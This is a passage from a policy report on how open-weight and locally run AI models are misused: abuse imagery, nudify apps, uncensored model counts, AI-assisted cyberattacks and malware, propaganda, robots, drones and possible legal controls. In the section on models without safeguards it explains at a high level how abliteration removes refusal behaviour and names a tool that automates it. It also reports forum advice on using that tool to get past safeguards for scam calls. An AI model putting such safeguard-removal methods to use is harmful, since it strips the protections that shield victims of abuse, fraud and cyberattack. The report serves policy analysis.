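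IWF analysts link the jump in videos to the release of several open video models in 2025, which offenders started using immediately. That is plausible, but the IWF doesn't record which model was used to make each video.

IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source models the "tool of choice" for offenders who make abuse imagery, because the models run on the offender's own device, accept any prompt and have no meaningful moderation. Analysts also saw offenders on dark-web forums warn each other against cloud-based models such as xAI's Grok Imagine. Some forums ban users who try to make abuse imagery with cloud-based models. The offenders worry that a company could keep their data and trace them.

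These warnings are good evidence that a provider's ability to keep records deters some offenders. But the same offenders kept making images with models that nobody could monitor. The forums may attract unusually cautious people, so they don't show what careless offenders use. IWF doesn't estimate what share of the images came from local models.

Many offenders adapt a general image model with a LoRA, a small file that alters what the model produces without changing its original weights. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 models on a single dark-web forum, including some trained to reproduce the likeness of known victims. The files are easy to share, and IWF expects that far more exist than it can find because offenders also exchange them through encrypted networks.

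Police cases provide limited information about the models used. In February 2025, Europol supported Operation Cumberland, in which authorities from 19 countries identified 273 suspects and arrested 25. The group distributed imagery made entirely by AI, but IWF's account of the operation doesn't specify which models the group used or where it ran them.

A US case shows more clearly how local misuse comes to light. In May 2024, federal prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, to produce thousands of images of children. Investigators reached him because Instagram had reported his account for distributing such images, and they then found evidence on his devices. If he had kept the images to himself, Instagram would not have made the report that started the investigation.

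Most of this imagery probably didn't come from phones. IWF says that people can train a LoRA on an ordinary laptop or desktop, and its analysts say many makers use powerful hardware and complicated methods that take months to master. Phones can now run capable image models, so a phone may be enough for simpler still pictures, but IWF publishes no figures on the devices offenders use. Mainstream hosted models were a poor option for these offenders because they might refuse requests or keep a record of them. But in 2025, IWF found hosted companion sites that offered sexual conversations with simulated child characters and generated illegal images alongside them. Members of the public had reached these sites through advertisements on mainstream social media.

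### Nudify apps and sexual images of adults

People make fake sexual images of adults with local tools or hosted apps, and published figures often don't separate the two. Users of local tools download an image model and often a LoRA trained on pictures of one person, while users of hosted "nudify" apps upload a photo and the operator's servers generate the image.

In the best count of local tools, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford reported in 2025 that nearly 35,000 model variants made to imitate identifiable people were available online and had been downloaded almost 15 million times in total. About 96% of the variants depicted women. Many were evidently meant for sexual images, but a variant that imitates an actor can also produce an ordinary portrait, so the numbers of variants and downloads are not counts of abusive pictures or victims.

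Hosted apps are much easier to use. IWF analysts report that these apps and bots can now turn anyone's public photo into a sexual video. In South Korea in 2024, networks on the messaging app Telegram circulated thousands of fake sexual images of people from more than 200 schools and universities, and from the military. More than 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers. They seem more likely to have used a simple app than a method that takes months to learn, but the IWF doesn't identify the software in its account.

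British children are also reporting more faked images of themselves. Report Remove, a UK service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports of apparently faked images in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The figures include ordinary image editing as well as AI, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*.

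Any phone can run a hosted app, because the phone only sends the photo and shows the result. So finding such an app on a suspect's phone doesn't mean that the phone made the picture. For the same reason, keeping open-weight models off phones would not stop abuse through these apps. The operator may well run an open-weight model on its own servers, but the authorities can at least pursue the operator. Nobody has measured how the total harm divides between hosted apps and local tools.

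### Counting models without safeguards

Language models with their refusals removed are easy to find. Casper (2025) reported in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that searching Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated" returned about 7,000 models. Abliteration finds the pattern of internal activity that leads a model to refuse and, without further training, alters the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern. A free program called Heretic automates this in as little as a few minutes, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

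A larger count followed in September 2026. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used 55 search terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and checked everything published by 15 prolific producers. An AI model classified 12,360 of the 17,727 results as connected with removing safeguards. Only 3,471 of these were original uncensored models. The rest were mostly compressed copies and mixtures of existing models, along with some harmful training data.

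The later search was much more thorough, so the rise from 7,000 to 12,360 doesn't mean the number nearly doubled in ten months. The count of abliterated models alone is a better guide to the trend. Michigan Public put it at more than 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

*Learning From the Best* (2026) found 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face in February 2026, so the 12,360 would make up less than half a percent of them. But a person who wants an uncensored model needs only one good one, and the compressed copies make it easier to run one on a small device.

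Download figures for uncensored models are less alarming than they sound. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 such models on Hugging Face, 25 of which had more than a million downloads. The most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had over 19 million. It is an ordinary base model that many researchers and companies build on. Its developer released it without training it to refuse requests, and nobody had removed any safeguards from it.

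Download counts don't measure how many people use a model. A test program that fetches a model every night can add 365 downloads in a year, while copying a model from a friend's memory stick adds none. Some users also have lawful reasons to want a model that never refuses. Michigan Public mentions security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. The same report describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched a bombing with an "uncensored" AI. The user was anonymous and the model unnamed, so the claim is hard to verify, and download counts would not help.

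Lin and colleagues examined 188 web-based AI applications and found 52 that ran on uncensored models. These 52 offered erotic role-play, uncensored chat, help with hacking and the writing of malicious code. They are hosted services, so users need only a browser. Lin and colleagues also found 229 applications that used uncensored models on GitHub, a site for sharing code. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* later used a different method and counted 1,643 that used or recommended them. People can download many such programs and run them privately, but how many people do so is unknown.

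### Cyberattacks with cheap open models

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* is about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model plan an attack, run hacking tools and try again when something fails. Security teams originally built them to test their own defences.

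The agency attributes the low cost of these attacks largely to the wide availability of such frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes it. The resellers provide unauthorised access to hosted models. The agency doesn't say how many attackers used each, or where the open models ran, which makes a large difference to who could notice the attack:

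| How the attacker gets the model | Who could notice before the attack reaches its target |
|---|---|
| Runs an open-weight model on their own computer | Nobody |
| Runs an open-weight model on a rented server | The cloud company, which has a customer record but may not inspect the requests |
| Sends requests to a company that hosts open-weight models | That company |
| Buys access to a closed model from an illegal reseller | The model's provider, although the account may lead to someone else |

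A hosted model was clearly good enough for some of these attackers, since the resellers have customers. A phone was probably too slow to run the model itself. The frameworks search exhaustively and learn from each failure, so the model has to process far more text than a phone could handle in a reasonable time. An attacker could still use a phone to direct a model on a server.

According to Martin, the agency found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that organisations could have prevented nearly everything it saw with good security practice. The frameworks are also noisy, so defenders can easily detect them for now. Both points matter for locally run models, because a target can fix its software or notice an intruder without knowing which model the intruder used.

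Three weeks earlier, officials had been more cautious. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that officials pointed to a surge in software flaws that companies were finding and fixing, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two accounts are compatible if attackers are mostly using AI to exploit old weaknesses faster. The frameworks' use in real attacks is well established. Artex, which currently receives the most attention, was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October. It is unclear how much of this activity would have happened anyway with hosted models.

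### PromptLock and other malware that calls a model

In August 2025, the security company ESET reported finding PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment. PromptLock contained written instructions for gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, and sent them to the model through Ollama, a program for running models locally. The model generated short scripts, which PromptLock ran to search the victim's files, copy them and encrypt them.

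ESET had found the program on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking, and had seen no attack that used it. Researchers at New York University soon explained that they had built it as a prototype for a study and uploaded it while testing whether security software would detect it.

PromptLock therefore counts as a safety experiment rather than a recorded attack. It shows that malware can use an open-weight model to write its scripts during an attack, and that people can easily mistake a malware sample for evidence of a crime.

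The prototype's model is almost 14 GB, and few victims' computers would have it installed or be able to run it without their owners noticing. An attacker would do better to keep the model on a server and have the malware send requests there than to run it on the victim's computer. A phone with 12 GB of memory could run the model only by streaming weights from storage. Ordinary ransomware encrypts files without a model. The main advantage of using one is that the scripts differ each time, which could make them harder to recognise.

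In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, malware that attackers had emailed to Ukrainian officials. It used an open-weight Qwen model to turn written descriptions into commands for collecting information and documents from the victim's computer. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence. LameHug sent its requests to Hugging Face's hosting service instead of running the model on the victim's computer or the hackers' own machines, so Hugging Face could have blocked the account.

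### Propaganda and fraud

There is at least one documented case of a propaganda network using self-hosted models. In September 2025, the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites, had stopped relying on Western AI companies and was self-hosting uncensored models based on Meta's Llama 3. The smallest Llama 3 model has eight billion parameters and would fit on a recent phone when compressed, but a network that fills many websites would probably use a server.

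Hosted models had served the same purpose. Sokhansanj describes a Russian-backed outlet that began using OpenAI's GPT-3 and then published 2.4 times as many articles a day, with no loss of persuasiveness. A propaganda network that runs its own model avoids the risk that a provider will close its account, but it is unknown whether running the model locally also makes the articles more effective.

In most propaganda cases, it is less clear whether a local model was used. A report that Sokhansanj cites found incidents of generative AI use in 80% of the countries that held elections in 2024. Investigators usually could not identify the model, except in a few cases where the creators said they had used ChatGPT. Local models may have been used in many of the other cases or in very few.

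The evidence on fraud is mostly criminals talking about models. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced users explained how to build cheap alternatives to WormGPT and FraudGPT, two chatbots sold to criminals. Michigan Public reports that a user on another forum asked how to get past an AI model's safeguards to make scam calls, and a second user recommended Heretic. Neither source traces a victim's loss to a model running on a criminal's own device. A model on a phone could easily write a scam message, but so could a hosted model if the request looked innocent enough, so the message alone is unlikely to reveal where it came from.

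## Counts and incident reports on robots and drones in use

Trade bodies and makers count robots, but nobody publishes how many run a language model or a vision-language-action model. Humanoids are among the robots most likely to run one, but they are still rare compared with factory arms and robot vacuum cleaners. People also steer many humanoids remotely. Armed drones with onboard image recognition are already in use in Ukraine, but they mostly rely on much simpler AI than these models.

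### How many robots there are

The first five figures in this table come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. The last is an estimate by the market research firm IDC.

| Kind of robot | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in operation | 5 million | 2025 |
| Industrial robots newly installed | over 600,000 | 2025 |
| Professional service robots sold | almost 250,000 | 2025 |
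| Consumer service robots sold | almost 34.2 million | 2025 |
| Full-size humanoids sold, above 140 cm | about 7,000 | 2025 |
| Humanoids shipped | nearly 25,000 | January to June 2026 |

China installed 354,000, or 59%, of the new industrial robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Most industrial robots are arms that repeat movements an engineer has programmed, so they don't need a general AI model.

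LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which reprints the federation's announcement, reports that 117,500 of the professional service robots were for transport and logistics. Consumer robots are mostly household machines. These figures cover 238 suppliers, and the federation does not scale them up to estimate the whole industry, so the true totals are higher.

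Humanoid counts depend heavily on the definition. Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoids and four-legged robots, shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). The federation's count of 7,000 includes few of these because it covers only tall humanoids meant for commercial work. Unitree's popular G1 is about 130 cm tall, and many of its buyers are researchers.

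Shipment counts differ even for one company over the same six months. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports that AgiBot, another Chinese maker, shipped over 8,600 humanoids in the first half of 2026, about 35% of the world total. According to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), AgiBot, citing a different research firm, puts the number at 9,700 and its share at 43.1%. AgiBot's figures imply a world total of about 22,500, below IDC's, so the two research firms probably count different machines as humanoids.

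UBTech sold far fewer in the same period, at 921 full-size humanoids, according to Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026).

### What the robots run

Unitree has added language models to products such as the G1. But as of September 2025 it was still testing its own general model for robot tasks in places such as its factory, and had not put it into wide use. Tech Buzz China's *Unitree Can Build the Body, Can It Build the Mind?* notes that customers largely supply the robots' intelligence themselves, and that university laboratories produced many of the best AI demonstrations on Unitree's machines.

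The customers are therefore a better clue to how the robots are used than the sales total. Research and education brought in 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue, and only about 9% of its sales were for industrial uses, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. The industrial revenue came mainly from robots that greet visitors and guide tours, according to Tech Buzz China. ChinaTalk's *Unitree Goes Public* (2026) reports that other buyers mostly want the robots for show, in shops, at tourist sites and in performances.

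A robot that dances or follows a set tour doesn't need a vision-language-action model. Researchers buy robots to program them, so they are the most likely to install a downloaded model. Thousands of humanoids may therefore belong to people who could run open-weight models on them, but revenue figures can't show how many do. Researchers also run these models on ordinary robot arms, which the humanoid counts don't include.

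Even if all the nearly 25,000 humanoids IDC counted ran such a model, they would equal only half a percent of the industrial robots in operation. That share could rise quickly, because IDC's count was more than five times as high as a year earlier.

### Humanoids with a person at the controls

The International Federation of Robotics says in its 2026 announcement that most current uses of humanoids are specialised and "often require human teleoperation", in which a person steers the robot remotely. A robot can look autonomous in a video while an operator chooses every movement. Tech Buzz China notes that Unitree's videos frequently show robots under remote control.

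The best-known home example is NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X. In July, Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported that it was due in US homes in late 2026, for $20,000 or $499 a month. It would not be fully autonomous at first, and operators would steer it. In October, the Russian technology magazine Computerra described NEO as already on sale but controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

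Remote operation restores a control point that local running removes. An operator can see what the customer wants done and refuse to do it, and the company can cut the connection. But the operator can also see inside the customer's home, and Mielnik notes that this has raised privacy concerns. Customers who want privacy therefore have a good reason to prefer a robot that runs its model locally.

Some operators steer robots in order to train models that may replace them. The Los Angeles Times article *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day steering a robot as it pours the same cup of coffee. Companies can use recordings of such work to train models that act without an operator, so robots may need less remote help as companies collect more recordings.

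### Deployments in factories, warehouses and homes

Companies publish much more about how many robots they have made than about how well the robots work. AgiBot, for example, had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, but that total does not show how many were doing useful work or how often people had to help them. n-tv's *Humanoide Roboter* (2026) reported in August that carmakers and logistics companies were testing humanoids, and that tests were also under way in homes.

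In November 2025, the US company Figure published one of the fuller accounts of paid work by humanoid robots. It reported that its robots had spent 11 months at a BMW factory in South Carolina, picking up sheet-metal parts and placing them for welding. They had run for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts, or about 72 an hour. Figure said it aimed for no human interventions in a shift, but that target does not show how often people stepped in.

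Agility Robotics, another US company, announced that its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 plastic storage boxes at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. The count shows that the robots did sustained work, but not how many robots or helpers it took.

In both cases, the robots repeated one narrow task in a place set up for it. A home is much less predictable, which helps explain why 1X started with operators. NEO is the clearest home deployment of 2026, but its sales do not measure what it can do without an operator. To show that, 1X would have to publish how many hours its robots worked and how much of that time an operator was in control.

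| Deployment | Task | Reported amount of work | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure at BMW, to November 2025 | Loading sheet-metal parts | Over 1,250 hours, over 90,000 parts | Aim of no interventions in a shift |
| Digit at GXO, to November 2025 | Moving storage boxes | Over 100,000 boxes | Not given |
| NEO in homes, 2026 | Household chores | Not given | Remote operators |

Four-legged robots have more established industrial jobs. ChinaTalk reports that companies use Unitree's to inspect power grids, subway tunnels and gas pipelines. A robot can patrol these sites with ordinary navigation software, without a general AI model.

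### Security flaws in commercial robots

People other than a robot's owner might also misuse it. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (April 2025) reported that two security researchers had found that a Unitree robot contained a remote-access service the company had not told users about. The researchers could not tell whether Unitree had intended to enable spying or had programmed the robot carelessly. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the US House committee on China, called the flaw a "direct national security threat".

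One of the researchers, Andreas Makris, then helped find a more serious flaw. According to Hackaday's *Unitree humanoid robot exploit looks like a bad one* (2025), it let an intruder within wireless range take complete control of a robot, and an infected robot could infect others nearby. The intruder might be able to use the robot's cameras or move its limbs. The flaw affected the G1 and H1 humanoids and the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots.

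*CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a public record of the flaw, gives the dates:

- On 14 May 2025, the researchers first contacted Unitree.
- On 20 July, the company indicated that a fix might take years.
- On 20 September, the researchers made the flaw public.

According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, Unitree stopped answering the researchers in July. On 29 September, nine days after the public disclosure, the company announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out. The disclosure seems to have been more effective than four months of private contact, although Unitree may have started work on the fixes earlier.

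It is less clear how well the fixes worked. Unitree's statement covered "the majority" of them, and an update protects only the robots that receive it. *CVE-2025-35027*, the entry kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), rates the flaw as high severity (7.3 out of 10). It lists affected software only up to the newest versions the researchers had tested, so it doesn't establish that later versions are safe.

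Many machines were potentially exposed. Unitree sold 33,294 four-legged robots and 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, according to Xinhua, but these totals include other models and robots sold after the disclosure.

This kind of intrusion gets around any safeguard in the AI model, because the intruder can send commands to the robot without going through the model. Running the model locally doesn't prevent this, because a robot that never sends data to a company can still have a vulnerable wireless connection. An owner who keeps the robot offline may also miss the update that fixes the fault.

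### Why armed drones recognise targets onboard

Both sides in the war in Ukraine use large numbers of small attack drones that a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. The video and the pilot's commands travel by radio. Jammers drown out these signals with noise. Hills and buildings can also block them as the drone descends, so pilots often lose contact in the last few seconds before the drone reaches its target.

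An onboard computer can take over for those seconds. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the connection still works. The computer then finds the target in each new picture and adjusts the drone's course without a signal from the pilot. A hosted model couldn't do this because jamming would cut the drone off from the server.

Some drones avoid radio jamming without AI by trailing a very thin optical fibre that carries the video and commands. But the fibre adds weight, limits how far the drone can fly and can snag or break.

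Bondar (2025) reports that onboard guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%, and that the number of drones needed per target fell from eight or nine to one or two. The figures appear in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US research organisation.

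The two sets of figures roughly agree, since

average drones needed per hit = 1 ÷ chance that one drone hits

At a 15% chance, the average is 6.7 drones, and at 75% it is 1.3. But the percentages come from wartime reports rather than a controlled trial, so units that receive the better drones may also have better pilots or choose easier targets. Developers also have a reason to quote their best results. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

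These drones were a small minority in the years with published figures. Bondar reports that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about one for every 200 of the roughly two million drones of all kinds that its manufacturers made that year. In July 2025, the software company Auterion announced plans to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones that year, so the kits would have equipped fewer than 1% of them. Other companies also make such kits, and the share may well have grown since.

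### How this differs from an open-weight language model

The network that follows a target usually only takes in a picture and outputs an object's position, sometimes with a label such as "tank" or "truck". Such a network cannot hold a conversation, write a program or plan a mission.

It can also be very small. YOLOv8n, one of the smaller versions of the widely used YOLO family of image-recognition networks, has 3.2 million parameters, which take up 6.4 megabytes at 16 bits each. The robot model π0 has about a thousand times as many. Small networks also run faster, which matters because a drone flying at 25 metres per second travels 10 metres during a 0.4-second computation.

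Anyone can download YOLO's weights too, so it fits the literal definition of an open-weight model. But the policy debate is mostly about general models, and most of the controls under discussion would do little to stop such drones. Training a language model to refuse harmful requests has no effect on a network that only finds vehicles in pictures, and that network would fall far below a legal threshold based on the amount of computing used in training.

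The hardware is not very distinctive either. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian drone, the V2U, that it said could search for and select targets by itself. It said the drone carried a computer from NVIDIA's Jetson Orin family, which researchers also use to run robot models. If the agency is right, the V2U does much more than follow a target that a pilot has marked. But the agency belongs to one side in the war, and a drone's parts don't show how reliably it chooses targets.

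### Recorded injuries and crimes

Robots have injured and killed people for decades, but most of those robots were ordinary industrial ones. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) counted 41 deaths, or between one and two a year. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) examined reports of severe workplace injuries from 2015 to 2022 and found 77 robot accidents, which caused 93 injuries. Fixed robots often crushed or cut off fingers, while mobile robots more often broke legs.

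Very few public reports describe a robot injuring someone while a general AI model was controlling it, and no well-documented case involves an open-weight model. There also seems to be no documented crime in which someone used such a model to make a robot hurt a person.

In a November 2025 lawsuit, Figure's former head of product safety alleged that the company's humanoid robots were strong enough to fracture a person's skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. The alleged malfunction injured nobody. The former employee also claimed that Figure had dismissed them for raising these concerns. Figure denied this and attributed the dismissal to poor performance.

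There is better evidence of people misusing robots by hacking into them. Australia's ABC News reported that in May 2024 hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several US homes and used at least one to shout racist abuse at a family. They needed only access to the robot's speaker and controls, not an AI model.

The short list of injuries is weak evidence that these robots are safe. Few of the robots work near the public, and many have an operator or a barrier between them and other people. The reporting systems would also miss many cases. US employers must report a death within eight hours, and an amputation, eye loss or hospital stay within 24 hours. They don't have to report a bruise or a near miss, and the rule doesn't cover a family injured by its own robot.

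US officials also use records from about 100 of the country's roughly 5,000 hospital emergency departments to estimate injuries from consumer products. If home robots sent 50 people to hospital in a year, the sample might contain only one of them. That person's record might describe the injury without identifying the robot's software.

Under a stricter rule, carmakers in the United States must report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was switched on, so regulators can at least count them. Reports under a similar rule for robots would need to include which model was running, where it ran, and whether a person was steering. Without those details, investigators could mistake an operator's error for a model's, or blame a model when an intruder was in control.

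## Legal and policy analysis of what can still be controlled

Some control remains even when no company hosts a model. Governments can set duties for developers, sharing sites can take files down, app stores can reject apps, and authorities can prosecute users. These measures work best before a model is released or after something harmful has left the device, and between those points they mostly make misuse less convenient.

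Inconvenience stops some people. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish releasing a model from making it accessible, which also depends on affordable hardware and easy-to-use software. A teenager looking for a one-button app gives up at a block that a programmer may get around in an afternoon.

### Training and compute thresholds

Developers have the most control during training, when they can leave dangerous material out of the data. In experiments, the effects of this filtering usually lasted longer than trained refusals, though it leaves gaps in what the model can tell legitimate researchers. Governments can require tests or reports, but they first have to decide which developers the requirements cover.

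Many lawmakers use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, because a developer can estimate it in advance and it roughly tracks ability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations. In the United States, an executive order of 2023 and California's SB 53 of 2025 both used 10^26. A common estimate is:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

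For each token, every active parameter takes about two operations to run the model and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The original of Millie 2, the strongest phone model described earlier, uses 6.7 billion parameters per token. If its developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which is an assumption, the total is about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, an eighth of the EU threshold. The table makes the same assumption for other sizes:

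| Active parameters | Training compute | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 2.7 × 10^23 | 3% |
| 6.7 billion (Millie 2's original) | 1.2 × 10^24 | 12% |
| 27 billion | 4.9 × 10^24 | 49% |
| 56 billion | 1.0 × 10^25 | 100% |

A model with 6.7 billion active parameters would need about 250 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. Estimates of training compute are especially low for mixture-of-experts models because only the active parameters count. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and the compute used to generate artificial training text. Both count under the Act, so the actual total could be much higher.

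A lower threshold would catch more phone models, along with many harmless ones whose developers would then have to pay for tests. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can instead designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It must also adjust the threshold when technology changes. Compute works reasonably well as a simple first filter, but falling below the threshold doesn't mean a small model is safe.

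### The decision to release

Withholding the weights is the surest way for a developer to keep control of a model, but it harms lawful users the most, because they lose the model too. A licence that forbids certain uses gives the developer much less control. Sokhansanj points out that copyright may not protect weights, since no human wrote them, and that a developer would have to enforce the licence across borders.

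Under the AI Act, offering a model for download counts as placing it on the market. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission treats 10^23 training operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, so all the model sizes in the table would normally qualify.

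Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation duties, and those outside the EU don't need a representative there. To qualify, they must publish the weights and let people access, use, modify and distribute the model for free. A licence that withholds any of these rights doesn't qualify, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* Meta's Llama licence therefore probably doesn't qualify. The remaining duties for a small open-source model concern copyright and training data, so they do almost nothing to prevent misuse.

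The exemption ends once a model counts as a systemic risk. Its developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft, though that protection achieves little once anyone can download them. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice recognises how hard it is to monitor a model after release, and so emphasises safeguards before release.

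These duties mostly don't apply to people who alter a published model. The Commission treats them as the developer of a new model only if they use more than a third of the original's training compute. Fine-tuning the model that Millie 2 is based on with 305 million tokens, the amount used in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, would take about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, or roughly 1/33,000 of that limit. Abliteration needs no training. A lower limit would burden every small company that adapts a model to its own documents, and people who share uncensored models anonymously could ignore it.

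China may soon regulate model release through export law. On 16 October 2026, its government proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data. The draft would not cover access to a model through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

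The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Existing Qwen and Kimi weights could therefore keep circulating. A new release containing restricted technology might still need a licence, in which case Beijing would gain a say before publication. The list is still a draft, but EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since 16 October.

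### Bans on tools for making abuse imagery

Lawmakers can also ban a particular kind of tool, whatever its size. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026. A supplier breaks them in either of two cases:

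- The system's intended purpose is to make such material.
- Its design makes such material a foreseeable and repeatable result without significant technical modification, and the supplier has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it.

The first case clearly covers a nudify app. The second puts pressure on developers of general image models, including those who publish weights. The regulation's introduction lists possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse requests and filtering prompts. Data cleaning is the hardest for someone with the weights to undo, so it is probably the best choice for an open release. When people get around the safeguards, the supplier must take corrective steps, but only those that are reasonable given how it released the system. This limit seems to exist because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

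It is less clear whether the ban covers someone who uploads only a LoRA file trained on one person's face. Under the AI Act, a model becomes a "system" only when someone adds further parts, such as an interface. Courts will also have to decide whether adding a ready-made LoRA is a "significant technical modification".

In February 2025, the UK government introduced a bill that would make it a crime to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to make child abuse imagery, with up to five years in prison. A possession offence lets police act when they find such a tool on a suspect's laptop, even if they find no images. But the offence covers only tools designed for this purpose, so an offender can avoid it by using a general model. Such laws can also deter people from testing whether models can produce this imagery. The UK government later proposed a defence for authorised testers, and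 the EU bans allow testing where national law permits it.

### Model-sharing sites

Sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, require users to identify themselves or ban an uploader. Their pages are public, so researchers can also search them for harmful projects. Sokhansanj proposes doing this continuously with automated tools.

In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a popular site for image models, banned models that imitate real people. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The ban made the models harder to find for a while and also removed ones that people used for harmless portraits.

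A determined uploader can share a model without a hosting site. The US agency NTIA, which advises the president on telecommunications policy, gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released through BitTorrent. BitTorrent users send pieces of a file directly to each other, so no single company can stop the downloads. The agency adds that takedown requests are more effective for large or heavily used models, because people usually run those in commercial data centres. A model that runs on a phone has no data centre operator who could be asked to stop running it.

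### App stores, phone systems and chips

Apple and Google decide which apps their stores offer, and most people install apps only from those stores. The companies could require a filter in every image app or an age check in every chatbot. That would reach casual users, but the companies have not enforced even simple rules consistently. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, reported finding dozens of nudify apps in both stores.

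App stores review an app but not the weights a user later loads into it, so a general program for running local models can pass review and then run an uncensored model. Banning all such programs would also take private, offline AI away from doctors and lawyers. Users can bypass the stores by running models in a web browser or installing Android apps from elsewhere. Google announced in August 2025 that it would begin blocking apps from unverified developers in four countries in September 2026, but it later promised to let experienced users override the block.

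Phone makers could go further and have the operating system or chip run only models they have approved. A chip would have difficulty distinguishing a language model from other software, because the model is mostly multiplication, which games and camera software also need. A list of forbidden files would be easy to defeat, because changing one weight changes the file's digital fingerprint. A list of permitted models would be harder to evade on a locked phone, but offenders could move to a PC. Users would also lose the independence from the phone maker that distinguishes open-weight models from Gemini Nano.

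Sokhansanj instead proposes "ethical runtime environments", optional software layers that check what a model does and that the owner can adjust or switch off. A therapist might use one to block replies that could harm a vulnerable patient. These layers could also work well when the owner and the user are different people, such as a parent and a child, but they can't restrain an owner who wants to cause harm.

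### Scanning on the device

A phone could check what a local model produces and report illegal material. How much control this restores and how much privacy users lose depend on what the phone checks for and who learns the result.

In August 2021, Apple announced a system that would use the iPhone itself to compare photos being uploaded to iCloud with fingerprints of known abuse images. Apple would review an account only after about 30 matches. Critics warned that governments could demand that Apple add other images, such as political ones, and Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.

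Such a system would miss most AI-made pictures anyway, because a new picture has no fingerprint on the list. The phone would need a classifier, a model that judges pictures it has never seen, and classifiers make mistakes. Suppose people generate 100 million pictures and 1,000 are illegal. A classifier that catches 90% of the illegal ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest would produce:

share of flags that are correct = 900 ÷ (900 + 100,000) = about 0.9%

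Staff would have to look at roughly 100,000 innocent pictures, some of them very private, to find 900 illegal ones. Requiring several flags per account would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss people who make only a few pictures.

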